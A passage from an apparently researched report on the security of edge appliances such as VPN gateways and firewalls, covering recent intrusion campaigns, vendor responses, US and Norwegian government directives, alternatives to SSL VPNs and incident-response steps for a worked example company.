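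The main operators were probably criminals. SOCRadar attributes the campaign to the Lynx/INC ransomware group, and the FBI and Secret Service describe brokers who offered access to affiliates of that group and of another called Payload. Arctic Wolf has not named a group, and has only low confidence that the operators speak Russian. States may have benefited too. In an alert, the Coast Guard and FBI warn of nation-state groups exploiting FortiGate flaws at ports and on ships, and treat this as part of the same trend, though they name no country. Eclypsium also cites the researcher Kevin Beaumont's finding that someone took classified documents from a defence contractor in Turkey. A broker can sell a login to any buyer, so a technology firm on the attackers' list shouldn't assume that only ransomware gangs have its password.

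### Use against other organisations

An edge appliance can be worth taking over even if its owner has nothing to steal. Intruders route their connections through hijacked devices, called relays, so that an attack seems to come from an ordinary business or home, and investigators who trace it back find another victim. The FBI found that one such network, Raptor Train, had infected more than 200,000 devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Some groups appear to get their relays from a supplier. In *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, describes one supplier that supports Chinese espionage with shared relays and scanning.

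Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* describes a network of chained office routers and firewalls whose users included Volt Typhoon. US authorities disrupted it around the turn of 2024, but Volt Typhoon had already begun to build a replacement, which Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) traces back to November 2023. The replacement's relays include Fortinet and Cisco appliances as well as home routers (Zorz, 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*).

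Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that Volt Typhoon can assemble a new chain of relays in less than two minutes. It uses a chain for about four hours on average and then cleans up. The lead researcher told Kapko that the group reserved certain types of device for certain positions in the chain. Blocking a list of known bad addresses does little against such a network because the list is out of date almost immediately.

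Volt Typhoon used these chains to attack systems that manage other systems, including Cisco's SD-WAN controllers. SD-WAN (software-defined wide area network) lets a company run the links between its offices from one central point. In February, *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026), an advisory by several agencies, warned that intruders had bypassed the controllers' login and gained lasting control. In October, Black Lotus Labs attributed exploitation of that flaw to Volt Typhoon. *Inside KeyDrift* (2026), by Cisco's research division Talos, is more cautious, giving the intruders a separate label, UAT-11473, and saying that their infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train.

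The malware that Cisco Talos found collected the keys that protect traffic between a victim's offices, so an intruder could use a device to spy on its owner. It also turned the controllers into relays for commands to other compromised machines, so the same device could hide attacks on others. The targets worked in satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research.

An owner can make a device less useful as a relay by limiting the connections it may start itself. A firewall's management side usually needs to reach only a few destinations, such as the manufacturer's update server, a time server and the company's log server. If it can connect to any address on the internet, an intruder can use it to relay traffic and send out stolen data.

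### Weak monitoring or weak code

One common explanation for states' interest in edge devices is that intruders go where defenders cannot see them. If so, they should also seek out other poorly monitored systems once they are inside. Another is that the devices' software is poor. In that case, intruders should exploit simple flaws, attack the same products repeatedly, and show less interest in products whose makers improve their code.

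The way intruders move inside networks fits the first explanation. Mandiant found that UNC5221 went from VPN gateways to virtualisation hosts, which run many virtual servers and seldom have endpoint agents. CrowdStrike describes the same path for Warp Panda. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a virtualisation host also gives an intruder control of every server that runs on it, so even a group that didn't care about detection would want one.

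A flaw in VMware's ESX virtualisation software is a better test. Warp Panda exploited it as a zero-day, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day*. Its known effect is to reduce what the host logs, not to give an intruder access. A group has little reason to use up a zero-day like that unless it cares a good deal about avoiding detection. UNC5807's choice to send stolen data out through the least monitored devices suggests the same concern.

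Other cases don't fit so well. Microsoft SharePoint runs on Windows servers, which can have endpoint agents, but a suspected Chinese espionage group still attacked it in 2025. Black Lotus Labs' researchers explain Volt Typhoon's interest in management systems partly by the few traces it left and partly by reach, since an intruder who controls the system that administers a whole network doesn't have to move through that network one machine at a time. Neither of the two common explanations covers reach, which is also a motive for attacking many edge appliances.

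The evidence for poor code comes partly from the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues examined. Two flaws were common among those in security and networking products. One was missing input checks, where software acts on text from a stranger without checking that it is harmless. The other was incomplete authorisation, where a function fails to check whether the user has permission. Google's analysts call these basic failures that makers can fix. They also note that command injection, which often results from a missing input check, tends to work reliably and is less complex than attacks on memory.

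SentinelOne explains that two recent Fortinet flaws left devices not checking the signature on a login service's confirmation, so anyone could log in as an administrator with a forged one. A third flaw let attackers log in to a victim's firewall with their own accounts on Fortinet's cloud service. UNC5221 used two zero-days in one VPN product within three months, which also fits the prediction of repeated attacks.

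Old components are a more indirect sign. In 2024 Eclypsium took apart the firmware of an Ivanti VPN gateway and found that it ran on a 2013 version of Linux that had received no updates since 2020. Software that old lacks many newer protections, but a flaw in an old component matters only if an intruder can reach it.

None of this proves that appliance code is worse than other business software. Attackers choose flaws that are easy to exploit, so a collection of exploited flaws will contain many simple ones regardless of the code's average quality. Charrier and colleagues found injection flaws across business products in general. A fair comparison would require equally thorough searches of several kinds of product, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The falling share of browser zero-days suggests that better code drives attackers to other targets, but attackers may also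 be hiding their exploits better, which would explain part of the fall.

The two explanations probably describe different stages of an intrusion, since weak code makes it easier to get in and weak monitoring makes it easier to stay. The evidence about monitoring is stronger on what intruders do once inside than on why they chose the gateway. Owners should therefore not expect better logs alone to keep intruders out, or better code to reveal intruders already inside.

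### The vendors' reply

Device makers respond that many victims had not installed updates or had configured their devices badly. After attackers published a large set of FortiGate passwords in 2021, Fortinet's *Malicious Actor Discloses FortiGate SSL-VPN Credentials* referred customers to an advisory from May 2019, so owners had had more than two years to fix the flaw behind the leak.

Fortinet gave a similar answer about FortiBleed. It told the magazine ITPro that this was not a new hack and that customers who followed best practice were already safe, according to *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices*. Ascend's *Fortinet FortiGate Advisory* (2026) reported that Fortinet's later analysis attributed the incident to reused credentials, weak passwords and the lack of a second login factor, and ruled out a new flaw.

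Much of this account is correct. Arctic Wolf found no confirmation that intruders got in mainly through a live Fortinet flaw. Some of the stolen passwords were random 25-character strings that nobody could have guessed, but malware had recorded them on infected computers. A second login factor would normally have stopped an intruder who had only the password.

Careful owners were not necessarily safe, however. Ampcus Cyber's *FortiBleed Campaign Targeted 75K Fortinet Firewalls & VPN Gateways Worldwide* says that many devices in a sample had fairly recent patches. Fortinet had also introduced a password hash that takes far longer to crack, but a firewall switched to it only when the administrator next logged in after the update. Even then, the old hash could remain in a hidden field that appears only when the most senior type of administrator exports the full configuration. An owner could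 therefore install every update and unknowingly keep the weaker hash.

The reply also does not cover zero-days. Customers had no patch to install when UNC5221 began exploiting BeyondTrust's appliances in August 2026. Some bad configurations come from the manufacturer, such as the default encryption key that every FortiGate shared. An owner assessing a device should record which default settings are unsafe until changed.

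### The questions applied to one gateway

In an invented but ordinary example, an AI developer with 300 staff has a firewall that also serves as its SSL VPN. The firewall has every available patch and requires a second login factor, and its administration page cannot be reached from the internet.

| Question | Answer | What an intruder would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Can it run an endpoint agent? | No | Freedom to load an implant without raising an alert |
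| What does it log, and where? | It sends connections and logins to a central server, but keeps administrators' commands locally | The ability to erase the record of any changes |
| Can its owner inspect its files and memory? | Files only, with the maker's integrity checker | A good chance that an implant in memory survives an inspection |
| How rarely does it restart? | Every six months, for updates | About three months on average before an implant in memory disappears |
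| Which passwords does it store? | The password of a service account with domain administrator rights | Control of most of the company's Windows computers |
| Which traffic crosses it? | Everything that remote staff send, some of it without further encryption | Passwords, session tokens and internal documents |
| Where can it send traffic? | Anywhere on the internet | A relay, and a way out for stolen data |

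The service account is the most serious weakness and probably the easiest to fix. The firewall needs it only to look up staff in the directory, which requires no administrator rights. If the account were restricted, an intruder would have to search the network noisily, like the one in SentinelOne's first case, who set off alarms. The company should also prevent ordinary accounts from adding computers to the directory by setting the number allowed to zero.

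Two other answers depend on settings. The team can send administrators' commands to the central log server and restrict the firewall's own connections to the few destinations it needs. Restarting the firewall more often would shorten the life of an implant that exists only in memory, but would not remove one that survives restarts.

The team can't add an endpoint agent or access the device's memory, because the maker controls both. These restrictions matter when the company chooses its next product. An intruder on the current gateway could still read each password as staff typed it. To prevent that, the company would have to move logins to a separate identity service.

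## Deciding which appliances to keep, replace or remove

A company can only assess the devices it knows it has. In September 2025, after intruders exploited two flaws in Cisco firewalls, CISA ordered US agencies to account for every Cisco ASA and Firepower device, check for signs of compromise, and disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported. In October it issued a similar order for products from F5, a large maker of load balancers. FedRAMP (2025), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, asked cloud providers to check whether they ran any of the F5 products. These included virtual machines and software for Kubernetes, a system that spreads applications over many servers, so a list of physical devices would have missed some of them.

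### Finding every exposed device

To find its edge appliances, a security team can start with the company's domain names and the internet addresses it owns or rents, including those in its cloud accounts. Public certificate logs list nearly all certificates issued for encrypted web connections, so a forgotten gateway often still appears there under a name like "vpn2". The team then scans every address from outside the network and records what responds. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of scanning to find undocumented devices, along with an inventory that records when support for each device ends.

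A scan misses devices that respond only to certain IP addresses or were off when it ran. Purchase records and support contracts may reveal these devices. Cloud bills can show a virtual firewall that a research team launched from a provider's catalogue without telling anyone. A company that has bought other companies should repeat the search under their old names, because an acquired firm's gateway may still be running, with accounts for people who left years ago.

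The team also needs to know whether any administration page is reachable from the internet. NCSC-FI (2025), Finland's national cybersecurity centre, advised owners to take such pages off public networks and told Fortinet's customers to check theirs immediately. An intruder who finds an open page with a weak password can get in without exploiting a software flaw. Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) mentions a Russian state campaign, described by Amazon's researchers, that targeted badly configured edge devices for years. The check should cover both IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer internet address systems, because a firewall rule written for one may not apply to the other.

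Free outside help with this work is becoming scarcer in the United States. CISA is ending six free security assessments for critical infrastructure operators because of concerns about workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026).

### A timetable for unsupported devices

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02 of 5 February 2026, usually shortened to BOD 26-02, orders civilian federal agencies to get rid of end-of-support edge devices. GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?* converts its deadlines into calendar months:

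| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Update unsupported software to a supported version, unless this would harm a critical function |
| May 2026 | Report every device they have that is on CISA's list of end-of-support products |
| February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within 12 months |
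| August 2027 | Remove the remaining unsupported edge devices |
| February 2028 | Have a permanent process that finds devices and removes them before support ends |

The text that Decipher quotes gives agencies one year to remove unsupported devices that are on CISA's list. They have another six months for the rest. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* simplifies this to one year for all unsupported devices.

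The directive does not bind private companies, though CISA, the FBI and Britain's NCSC urge them to follow it. CISA's list is not public, so companies have to collect end-of-support dates from the makers. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA has also promoted OpenEoX, a common machine-readable format in which makers can publish those dates.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, agencies bear most of the cost and have to find the money for replacements within 24 months. The directive exempts cloud services bought through FedRAMP and systems that control industrial machinery. The directive's introduction, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, points out that federal policy already required agencies to budget for replacing unsupported systems. A company can do the same by entering a replacement date and cost in its budget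 when it buys a device.

A company with a few dozen appliances does not need two years, and should probably begin continuous discovery earlier than the directive does. Leaving it until last may suit an agency with thousands of devices and many separate networks. But a weekly scan from outside the company's network is easy to set up, and without one the company may spend months replacing the devices it knows about while a forgotten gateway stays online.

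The directive would not have prevented many of the campaigns in this history, because state intruders exploited zero-days in products that BeyondTrust, Citrix and Ivanti still supported. The decision to remove unsupported devices is easy, because nobody will fix their next flaw, but deciding what to do with supported ones means choosing between designs.

### Norway's advice to leave SSL VPNs

NSA and CISA (2021) advised organisations to avoid SSL VPNs and choose products based on IPsec and Internet Key Exchange (IKE). IPsec is a public standard for encrypting traffic between two machines, and IKE is the standard way for them to prove their identities and agree on keys. SSL VPNs have no equivalent standard. They use standard web encryption, but each maker adds its own code to carry network traffic through it. The agencies argued that this custom code adds risk even when the encryption is sound.

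In May 2024, Norway's National Cyber Security Centre advised all organisations to replace SSL VPNs by the end of 2025, and those in critical infrastructure or subject to Norway's Security Act to do so by the end of 2024, according to SoS-VO's *Norway Recommends Replacing SSL VPN to Prevent Breaches*. The centre based its advice on how serious the flaws in these products were and how often attackers had exploited them.

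TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* lists the steps recommended by Norway's National Cyber Security Centre. An organisation should reconfigure its gateway to use IPsec with IKEv2, the newer key exchange protocol, or replace the gateway if it does not support this. It should then move its users over, turn off the SSL VPN and confirm that it no longer responds, block all incoming TLS traffic to the gateway, and authenticate users with certificates. Where IPsec is impossible, the centre suggested 5G mobile connections.

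Vumetric's *Norway recommends replacing SSL VPN to prevent breaches* (2024) reports that Norway advised organisations to log VPN activity centrally and restrict logins by country until they could replace their SSL VPNs. Country restrictions stop a lot of crude password guessing but do little against a group like Volt Typhoon, which can connect through a hijacked router in the victim's own country.

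The centre acknowledged that IPsec products have flaws too, but expected them to expose less code and leave less room for configuration mistakes. Within weeks, on 31 May 2024, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability impacting Check Point Network Security Gateways (CVE-2024-24919)* (2024) warned of a critical flaw in Check Point gateways, including those set up for remote access over IPsec. Norway's security authority raised its assessment of the danger, partly because many Norwegian organisations used the product, according to Digi.no's *NSM øker farenivået etter sårbarhetsfunn* (2024).

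The Check Point case is weaker evidence against the advice than it first appears, because attackers reached the flaw through a web service on the gateway, not through IPsec. A company that had switched to IPsec but left web services running was still exposed. Also blocking web-type traffic to the gateway, as Norway recommended, would probably have protected it from outsiders.

More recent flaws do concern the key exchange. In June 2026 the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL, reported two in Check Point's remote-access products in *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Check Point Remote and Mobile Access VPN-producten* (2026). Both involved faulty checks of users' identities and certificates in installations that used IKEv1, an outdated key-exchange protocol. An owner therefore needs to check which versions a gateway accepts, since a product that supports IKEv2 may still accept IKEv1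 from old laptops.

Norway's deadlines have passed, but there seem to be no published figures on how many organisations met them, or on whether those that did had fewer break-ins. The main argument for IPsec is still that a standard protocol with less code gives attackers less to exploit. That reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured how large the benefit is.

### Fortinet's withdrawal

Fortinet's customers have had to make the choice anyway. Fortinet's SSL VPN had two modes, described in its *SSL VPN best practices*. In tunnel mode, a program on the laptop carries traffic for a wide range of applications into the company network. In web mode, staff reach a limited set of services through a browser.

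Fortinet withdrew SSL VPN in stages. Version 7.4.1 of its software turned web mode off by default, hid the SSL VPN menus and added warnings, according to Fortinet's *Update SSL VPN default behavior and visibility in the GUI 7.4.1*. The company later removed both web mode and tunnel mode from models with 2 GB of memory or less, and from some other entry-level models. Version 7.6.3, released on 17 April 2025, removed tunnel mode from every model. Web mode remains under the name "Agentless VPN", but only on the larger rack-mounted firewalls, according to the reseller BOLL's *FortiOS 7.6.3* (2025). It is off by default, and turning it on again puts an SSL VPN back on the internet.

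Fortinet's *SSL VPN tunnel mode to IPsec VPN migration* presents the migration as a move from a proprietary design to a standard one that improves security, speed and compatibility. Attacks on SSL VPN are clearly part of the background too. In *CVEs affecting Fortinet FortiOS products*, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to assume compromise and reset every credential associated with the device if their Fortinet SSL VPN might have been exposed during campaigns going back to 2023.

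The update does not convert old SSL VPN settings to IPsec. Administrators have to build and test the IPsec connection before installing it, or staff lose remote access when the firewall restarts. Fortinet recommends running both the SSL VPN and IPsec during the change. While both are running, the firewall exposes the code of both, so it is worth setting a fixed date to turn off the SSL VPN and scanning afterwards to confirm that it is off.

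Companies used SSL VPNs partly because hotels and some internet providers block normal IPsec traffic. Newer Fortinet versions can carry IPsec over port 443, which most networks allow because websites use it. To follow Norway's advice, a company that relies on this needs a rule that distinguishes IPsec from web traffic, because closing port 443 would block both.

Fortinet's example configuration uses a pre-shared key, a single secret that the firewall and all the laptops hold. The company says it chose this for simplicity. Certificates take more work because the owner has to issue one to every laptop, but stealing one laptop's certificate does not expose a secret that the others use. The extra work seems worthwhile after FortiBleed, in which attackers copied configurations from large numbers of firewalls. Changing the protocol alone would not have stopped those attackers from logging in with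 stolen passwords.

Owners can delay the change by staying on version 7.4, but probably for less than a year. In *【Notice】Future operational policy following discontinuation of SSL-VPN tunnel mode by Fortinet* (2025), InfiniCLOUD expects that version to remain available until November 2027. The insurer Coalition welcomed Fortinet's decision but expected attackers to target businesses that were slow to move.

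### Admitting users to applications instead of networks

IPsec changes how a laptop connects, but the laptop can still end up with access to a whole network. In June 2024, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies addressed this problem in CISA's *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security*, citing more than 22 VPN-related flaws that attackers had exploited and the broad access an intruder often gains from just one of them.

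The agencies recommend moving towards zero-trust network access, a design that checks the user and device separately for each application. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example wants the same document. Her laptop contacts an access broker, which checks her identity, her second login factor, the state of her laptop, and whether her role allows her to use the file server. If all the checks pass, the broker connects her to that server only. It repeats the checks periodically during the session and whenever she opens another application.

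In many products, a small program inside the company's network, called a connector, makes an outgoing connection to the broker. The company then needs no gateway of its own that accepts connections from the internet, so an attacker who scans its addresses finds no gateway to attack. Other products still need such a gateway on the company's premises, so buyers should ask which kind a product is.

The agencies also describe cloud services that bundle an access broker with web filtering and a firewall. The industry calls this bundle secure service edge (SSE), or secure access service edge (SASE) when it also includes the links between offices. These labels indicate who runs the equipment more than how narrowly it limits access. A company can host a strict access broker itself, and a provider's service may be an ordinary VPN that lets users reach everything.

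| Option | What strangers can still reach | Who runs it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL VPN with fewer features | The login page and the code behind it | The company | Frequent urgent patching, and a later move if the maker withdraws it |
| IPsec VPN | The key-exchange service, and any web service left on | The company | New settings and certificates on every laptop |
| Self-hosted zero-trust access | The broker's public entrance | The company | Rules for every application, and work on old ones that don't fit |
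| Cloud-run gateway or broker | The provider's service, which other customers share | The provider, under rules the company sets | A recurring fee, usually per user, and dependence on the provider |

Keeping an SSL VPN can be reasonable for a short time. The owner can remove unused features, limit which servers each group of staff can reach, and keep administration off the VPN. SonicWall's *EU Radio Frequency Directive (RED) Cybersecurity Instruction Reference Guide* recommends the last two measures for that company's firewalls. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login. They help less against a flaw that attackers can exploit before logging in, because the login code has to stay exposed.

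Some companies may not need a VPN for most of their staff. Truesec, a Swedish firm that investigates break-ins, argues in *Remote Access* that people usually need particular data, an application or a remote desktop, not a connection to the network. Where a VPN is unavoidable, Truesec prefers IPsec and insists on a second login factor, continuous patching and strict limits on what users can reach. The firm sells advice on such changes, but a company can check the argument against a month of its own VPN logs by counting how many staff used anything other than a few web applications.

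The joint guidance is more useful for explaining the designs than for proving that one is safer. It counts 22 flaws but gives no matching count for access brokers, and no figures for how many of each are in use. The agencies rely on vendors' pages for some explanations, including one from Palo Alto Networks, which sells SASE. Waterfall Security, which sells hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, contributed to the guidance, which recommends such hardware for the most critical systems. The agencies tell readers to analyse their own needs before choosing.

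The guidance describes SD-WAN as one of the most effective ways to route traffic to these cloud services, but several agencies later warned, in 2026, that intruders had gained lasting control of Cisco's SD-WAN controllers. A company that replaced its VPN gateway with a bundle containing such a controller could have exchanged one exposed device for another with more control over its network.

### The case against replacement

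Access brokers also have serious flaws. At the DEF CON conference in August 2025, researchers from the security firm AmberWolf showed how to bypass the login checks of Zscaler and Netskope, two of the largest providers. Zscaler's servers did not properly check the signature on a login confirmation, the same kind of mistake that SentinelOne described in Fortinet's firewalls. The researchers also found a fixed key in Check Point's Perimeter 81, which TechRadar had named the best business VPN in its article on Norway's advice. The key gave access to other customers' logs.

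A cloud provider can repair its own servers for every customer at once, while an appliance maker has to wait for each owner to install an update. Tsai and Chang's attack on Twitter showed how long even a capable company can take to install one. For a company without staff on call at weekends, this may be the deciding advantage of cloud services.

The disadvantage is that a single intrusion at the provider could expose thousands of customers, none of whom can examine the provider's machines. If the service also decrypts web traffic to look for malicious files, as the joint guidance describes, an intruder there might read some of what customers send. An AI developer using the service would have to trust one more company's security.

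A cloud access service can fail even without an attack. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, caused widespread login failures in its access service for more than an hour. Companies that rely on such a service need another way for a few administrators to get in. If that emergency route is an old SSL VPN that stays on all year, they lose most of the benefit of switching to the service. A gateway that stays off until someone physically turns it on is a better option.

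Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial supervisor, lists dependence on service providers among the risks to the firms it oversees, and notes that alternative solutions can bring significant cost and complexity. Norway's cybersecurity centre has told organisations to stop using SSL VPNs and recommended IPsec instead. A company can run IPsec itself, so it can follow this advice without depending on a service provider.

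### Insurers' figures

Insurers know which devices their customers expose to the internet and which customers later make claims, so their data could show how much the design matters. In its 2024 claims report, Coalition found that customers with exposed Cisco ASA devices were almost five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without. Customers with exposed Fortinet devices were about twice as likely to make a claim as those without.

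These ratios don't show that removing the device would cut the risk by the same factor. Companies with such firewalls tend to be larger than those with none, and larger companies make more claims of every kind, including some unrelated to the firewall. For example, they have more staff who can fall for a fraudulent payment request. A fairer comparison would match companies by size and industry and count only claims for attacks that began with remote access.

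The claims also mostly concern criminals. A business claims when ransomware stops its work or a fraudster diverts a payment, but a state intruder who quietly copies files may cause no loss that anyone notices or claims for. The figures are a good reason to remove an exposed gateway if ransomware is the main worry. They are indirect evidence at best about state intrusions, though criminals and state intruders use many of the same flaws.

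### Decisions for one company

Suppose the AI developer with 300 staff completes its inventory. Besides the firewall that doubles as an SSL VPN, it finds an unsupported gateway from a start-up it bought, a virtual load balancer in a research team's cloud account, and a mail gateway.

The team removes the old gateway first. Nobody should need it, so they can disconnect it the same day and keep the device in case investigators want to examine it. The load balancer has to stay reachable because it serves the company's public product, but its administration page does not need to be, so the team closes that page to the internet and finds someone to take responsibility for updates. The mail gateway is still supported and can stay until its contract ends, when the company can compare it with filtering by its email provider.

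The VPN logs show that about 250 people use only a document system and an internal website, so they can move to an access broker run by a cloud provider. The other 50, mostly engineers, need connections that the broker handles badly, so the company sets up IPsec with certificates for them on the existing firewall. It then turns off the SSL VPN and scans the firewall from outside.

A small team may find it hard to maintain the two remote access systems this arrangement requires. Using IPsec for all 300 people would be simpler and would avoid a new provider, but it would give 250 of them a network connection they don't need. If the team can write strict firewall rules for those 250, IPsec for everyone may be the better choice. The decision depends more on what the team can keep patched and monitored than on which design is better in theory.

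### The maker as a way in

An owner who chooses a sensible design can still be harmed by an intrusion at the manufacturer. On 15 October 2025 F5 announced that a state intruder, which it had discovered that August, had spent a long time in its development systems. F5 did not name the country. The intruder took source code for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed or fixed. F5 said it had found no sign that anyone had altered its software.

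Source code makes it easier to search for new flaws, and notes on unfixed flaws make that search unnecessary. FedRAMP relayed CISA's assessment that the situation posed an unacceptable risk and could lead to the full compromise of customers' systems. Customers could install the updates that F5 released with the announcement, but they can't know what else an intruder might find in the stolen code, perhaps years later. An F5 load balancer in front of something valuable therefore deserves closer monitoring than its patch level alone would suggest.

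In September 2025 SonicWall disclosed that an intruder had copied customers' firewall configurations from its online backup service. It first said fewer than 5% of firewalls were affected, but in October said the theft covered every customer who had used the service. In November it blamed a state-sponsored group, without naming a country. The files contained encrypted passwords and details of each customer's network layout. A customer whose firewall was fully patched and had no administration page on the internet could still have had to change every password stored on it.

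Buyers can reduce these risks through the contract, though a small customer may have to settle for choosing the maker whose standard terms come closest. Most of the useful demands follow from things that have already gone wrong:

- A written end-of-support date for each product, with at least a year's notice before the maker withdraws a feature.
- Security updates for that whole period at no extra charge, each with a public advisory, including for flaws that the maker found itself. Palo Alto's customers lacked such an advisory in 2019.
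- Prompt notice when attackers exploit a flaw, and when someone breaks into the maker's development systems or takes customer data.
- No shared default keys or passwords, and a choice to keep configuration backups off the maker's servers or encrypt them with a key that only the customer holds.
- Complete logs in a form the customer can export, and a way to copy the device's disk and memory after a suspected break-in.
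- From a cloud provider, a record of when its staff access the customer's data, and help with moving to a competitor.

A maker that refuses to let customers examine an appliance's memory will rarely change its product for one contract. It still helps to know before the purchase whether a maker allows this, because it affects how well the buyer could investigate an intrusion later.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, makers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, which would probably include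 a theft like the one at F5.

From 11 December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is normally used for less time. A buyer signing a contract in 2026 can ask for these terms early, since any maker that wants to keep selling in Europe is already preparing to meet them.

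The reporting duty starts only when the maker knows about the exploitation. BeyondTrust began looking for a flaw about four weeks after the first known attacks on its appliances, so a 24-hour reporting deadline could not have helped its customers during that time. The law mainly covers products, while independent cloud services generally fall under separate EU rules for service providers. A company that replaces its appliance with a cloud gateway may therefore have to write into its contract some protections that the law would have given it with the appliance.

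## Patching before and after exploitation begins

Even a careful buyer will sometimes be warned of a serious flaw in a device, and intruders may have been exploiting it for weeks by then. The response has to work whether or not someone already controls the device.

### From the warning to a closed case

CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Ivanti Connect Secure (ICS)* (2026), an alert from the French government's incident-response team, lists what to do in order of priority. It concerns a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, the SSL VPN gateway formerly sold as Pulse Secure, but most of the advice applies to any maker's device. With two additions from earlier campaigns, it gives a workable sequence:

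1. Confirm exposure. Look up the affected versions in the inventory and check whether the vulnerable feature is on.
2. Mitigate or disconnect. A mitigation is a change of settings that blocks the attack without fixing the flaw. If there isn't a reliable one, cut the device off from both the internet and the internal network, but leave the power on.
3. Preserve evidence. Copy the logs to another system. If the appliance is a virtual machine, take a snapshot of its disk and memory.
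4. Patch, or rebuild the device first if there are signs of an intruder.
5. End all sessions, because a patch may leave existing session tokens valid.
6. Change credentials, including every password, key and certificate that the device stored and every password that crossed it in readable form. Doing this before patching would let an intruder steal the new ones too.
7. Check for earlier entry, on the device and on the systems it could reach. The search should go back to the first known attack anywhere, which may be weeks before the warning.

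CISA's guidance for US agencies uses a different order. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a team has two hours to judge how urgent the flaw is, then the rest of the first day to collect evidence and patch. Between the sixth and twenty-fourth hours, it starts to isolate affected systems, taking care not to alert the intruder too early. The team spends the second day on analysis and must report by the end of the third.

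CERT-FR's first step is to isolate the device. Waiting to disconnect it makes sense if an intruder has probably spread to other systems and the team can watch what happens there, since a sudden disconnection may prompt the intruder to erase traces and switch to another route. A small company that can't monitor an intruder in real time gains little from waiting. Unplugging the network cable also leaves the device's memory intact, so the company can still collect evidence from it afterwards.

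CERT-FR recommends changing credentials only if the owner finds signs of compromise. Otherwise it advises updating the device and watching the accounts connected to it. Not having to change credentials saves a lot of work, but this approach relies on the device recording enough for the owner to notice a break-in.

### A gateway with every patch installed

The attack behind the French alert left very few signs. On 5 October 2026 the security company Volexity began investigating suspicious activity at a customer, and traced it to an Ivanti gateway that had every available update. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) reports that an intruder had been exploiting three flaws together since 3 October. The first let the intruder skip the login, the second let them write files to the device, and the third gave them root access, or complete control of the operating system.

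The intruder took the directory password stored on the gateway, then used a compromised service account to search the directory for administrators' passwords and the recovery keys for encrypted disks. The intruder exploited the flaws again to send each command, so there was no implant to find. The intruder also deleted the log entries that recorded the attack. Volexity and Ivanti reconstructed the attack from copies of the gateway's memory and disk and from files the gateway saved when its software crashed.

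Nobody has publicly linked this intruder to a state. Judging by the choice of target, Volexity thinks the motive was criminal, but it has low confidence in this. A state intruder could have used the same flaws just as effectively.

*Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an advisory in which Ivanti says it had found "a portion of this vulnerability" through its own security programme and fixed that portion in version 25.1.3.0 in July. Ivanti was still adapting the fix for its other supported versions when the attacks began. Customers on the July version were not safe either, since CERT-FR lists it among the affected versions.

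Skilled attackers may have found the flaw by studying the July fix while other customers were still waiting for it, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

The earliest confirmed attack took place on 1 October, according to the security company Defused Cyber, which Zorz cites. Ivanti released its first patches on 13 October. They covered two of the three flaws, and CISA gave agencies until that Friday to install them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited*). By the end of the month, updates were available to fix the whole chain (Delgado, 2026, *Ivanti Connect Secure Chain Fixes Ship, KEV Due Nov 2*). These updates fixed two further flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*). Attackers therefore had 12 days before any patch existed and about a month before a full fix was available.

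The first patches were still worth installing immediately. They closed the login bypass, and an outsider who can't get past the login can't reach the flaw that gives root access.

Ivanti told customers to run its integrity checker but warned that the tool would find nothing, because this attack changed code only in memory and restored the settings it altered. Claessens (2026) also warned in *Ivanti livre les derniers correctifs pour les failles zero-day exploitées* that past intrusions could stay invisible after the final patches. An owner whose gateway was online in early October should therefore change the gateway's credentials even if every check comes back clean.

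### Reasons to disconnect at once

The clearest official example of disconnecting first is CISA's January 2024 order, which followed two zero-days in the same Ivanti product. Ivanti disclosed them on 10 January with a mitigation but no patch, and on 19 January CISA told agencies to apply that mitigation. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* replaced part of that instruction with an order for agencies to disconnect every Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure device by 11:59 p.m. on Friday 2 February.

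Ivanti released its first patches on the same day as the order for agencies to disconnect its products, but an agency could have installed the patch on a device that an intruder already controlled, with no reliable way of telling. CISA explained that some intruders had found ways around both the mitigation and the detection methods, and that some had left so few traces that the integrity checker was of limited use. Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024) reported that officials had identified about 15 agencies using the products.

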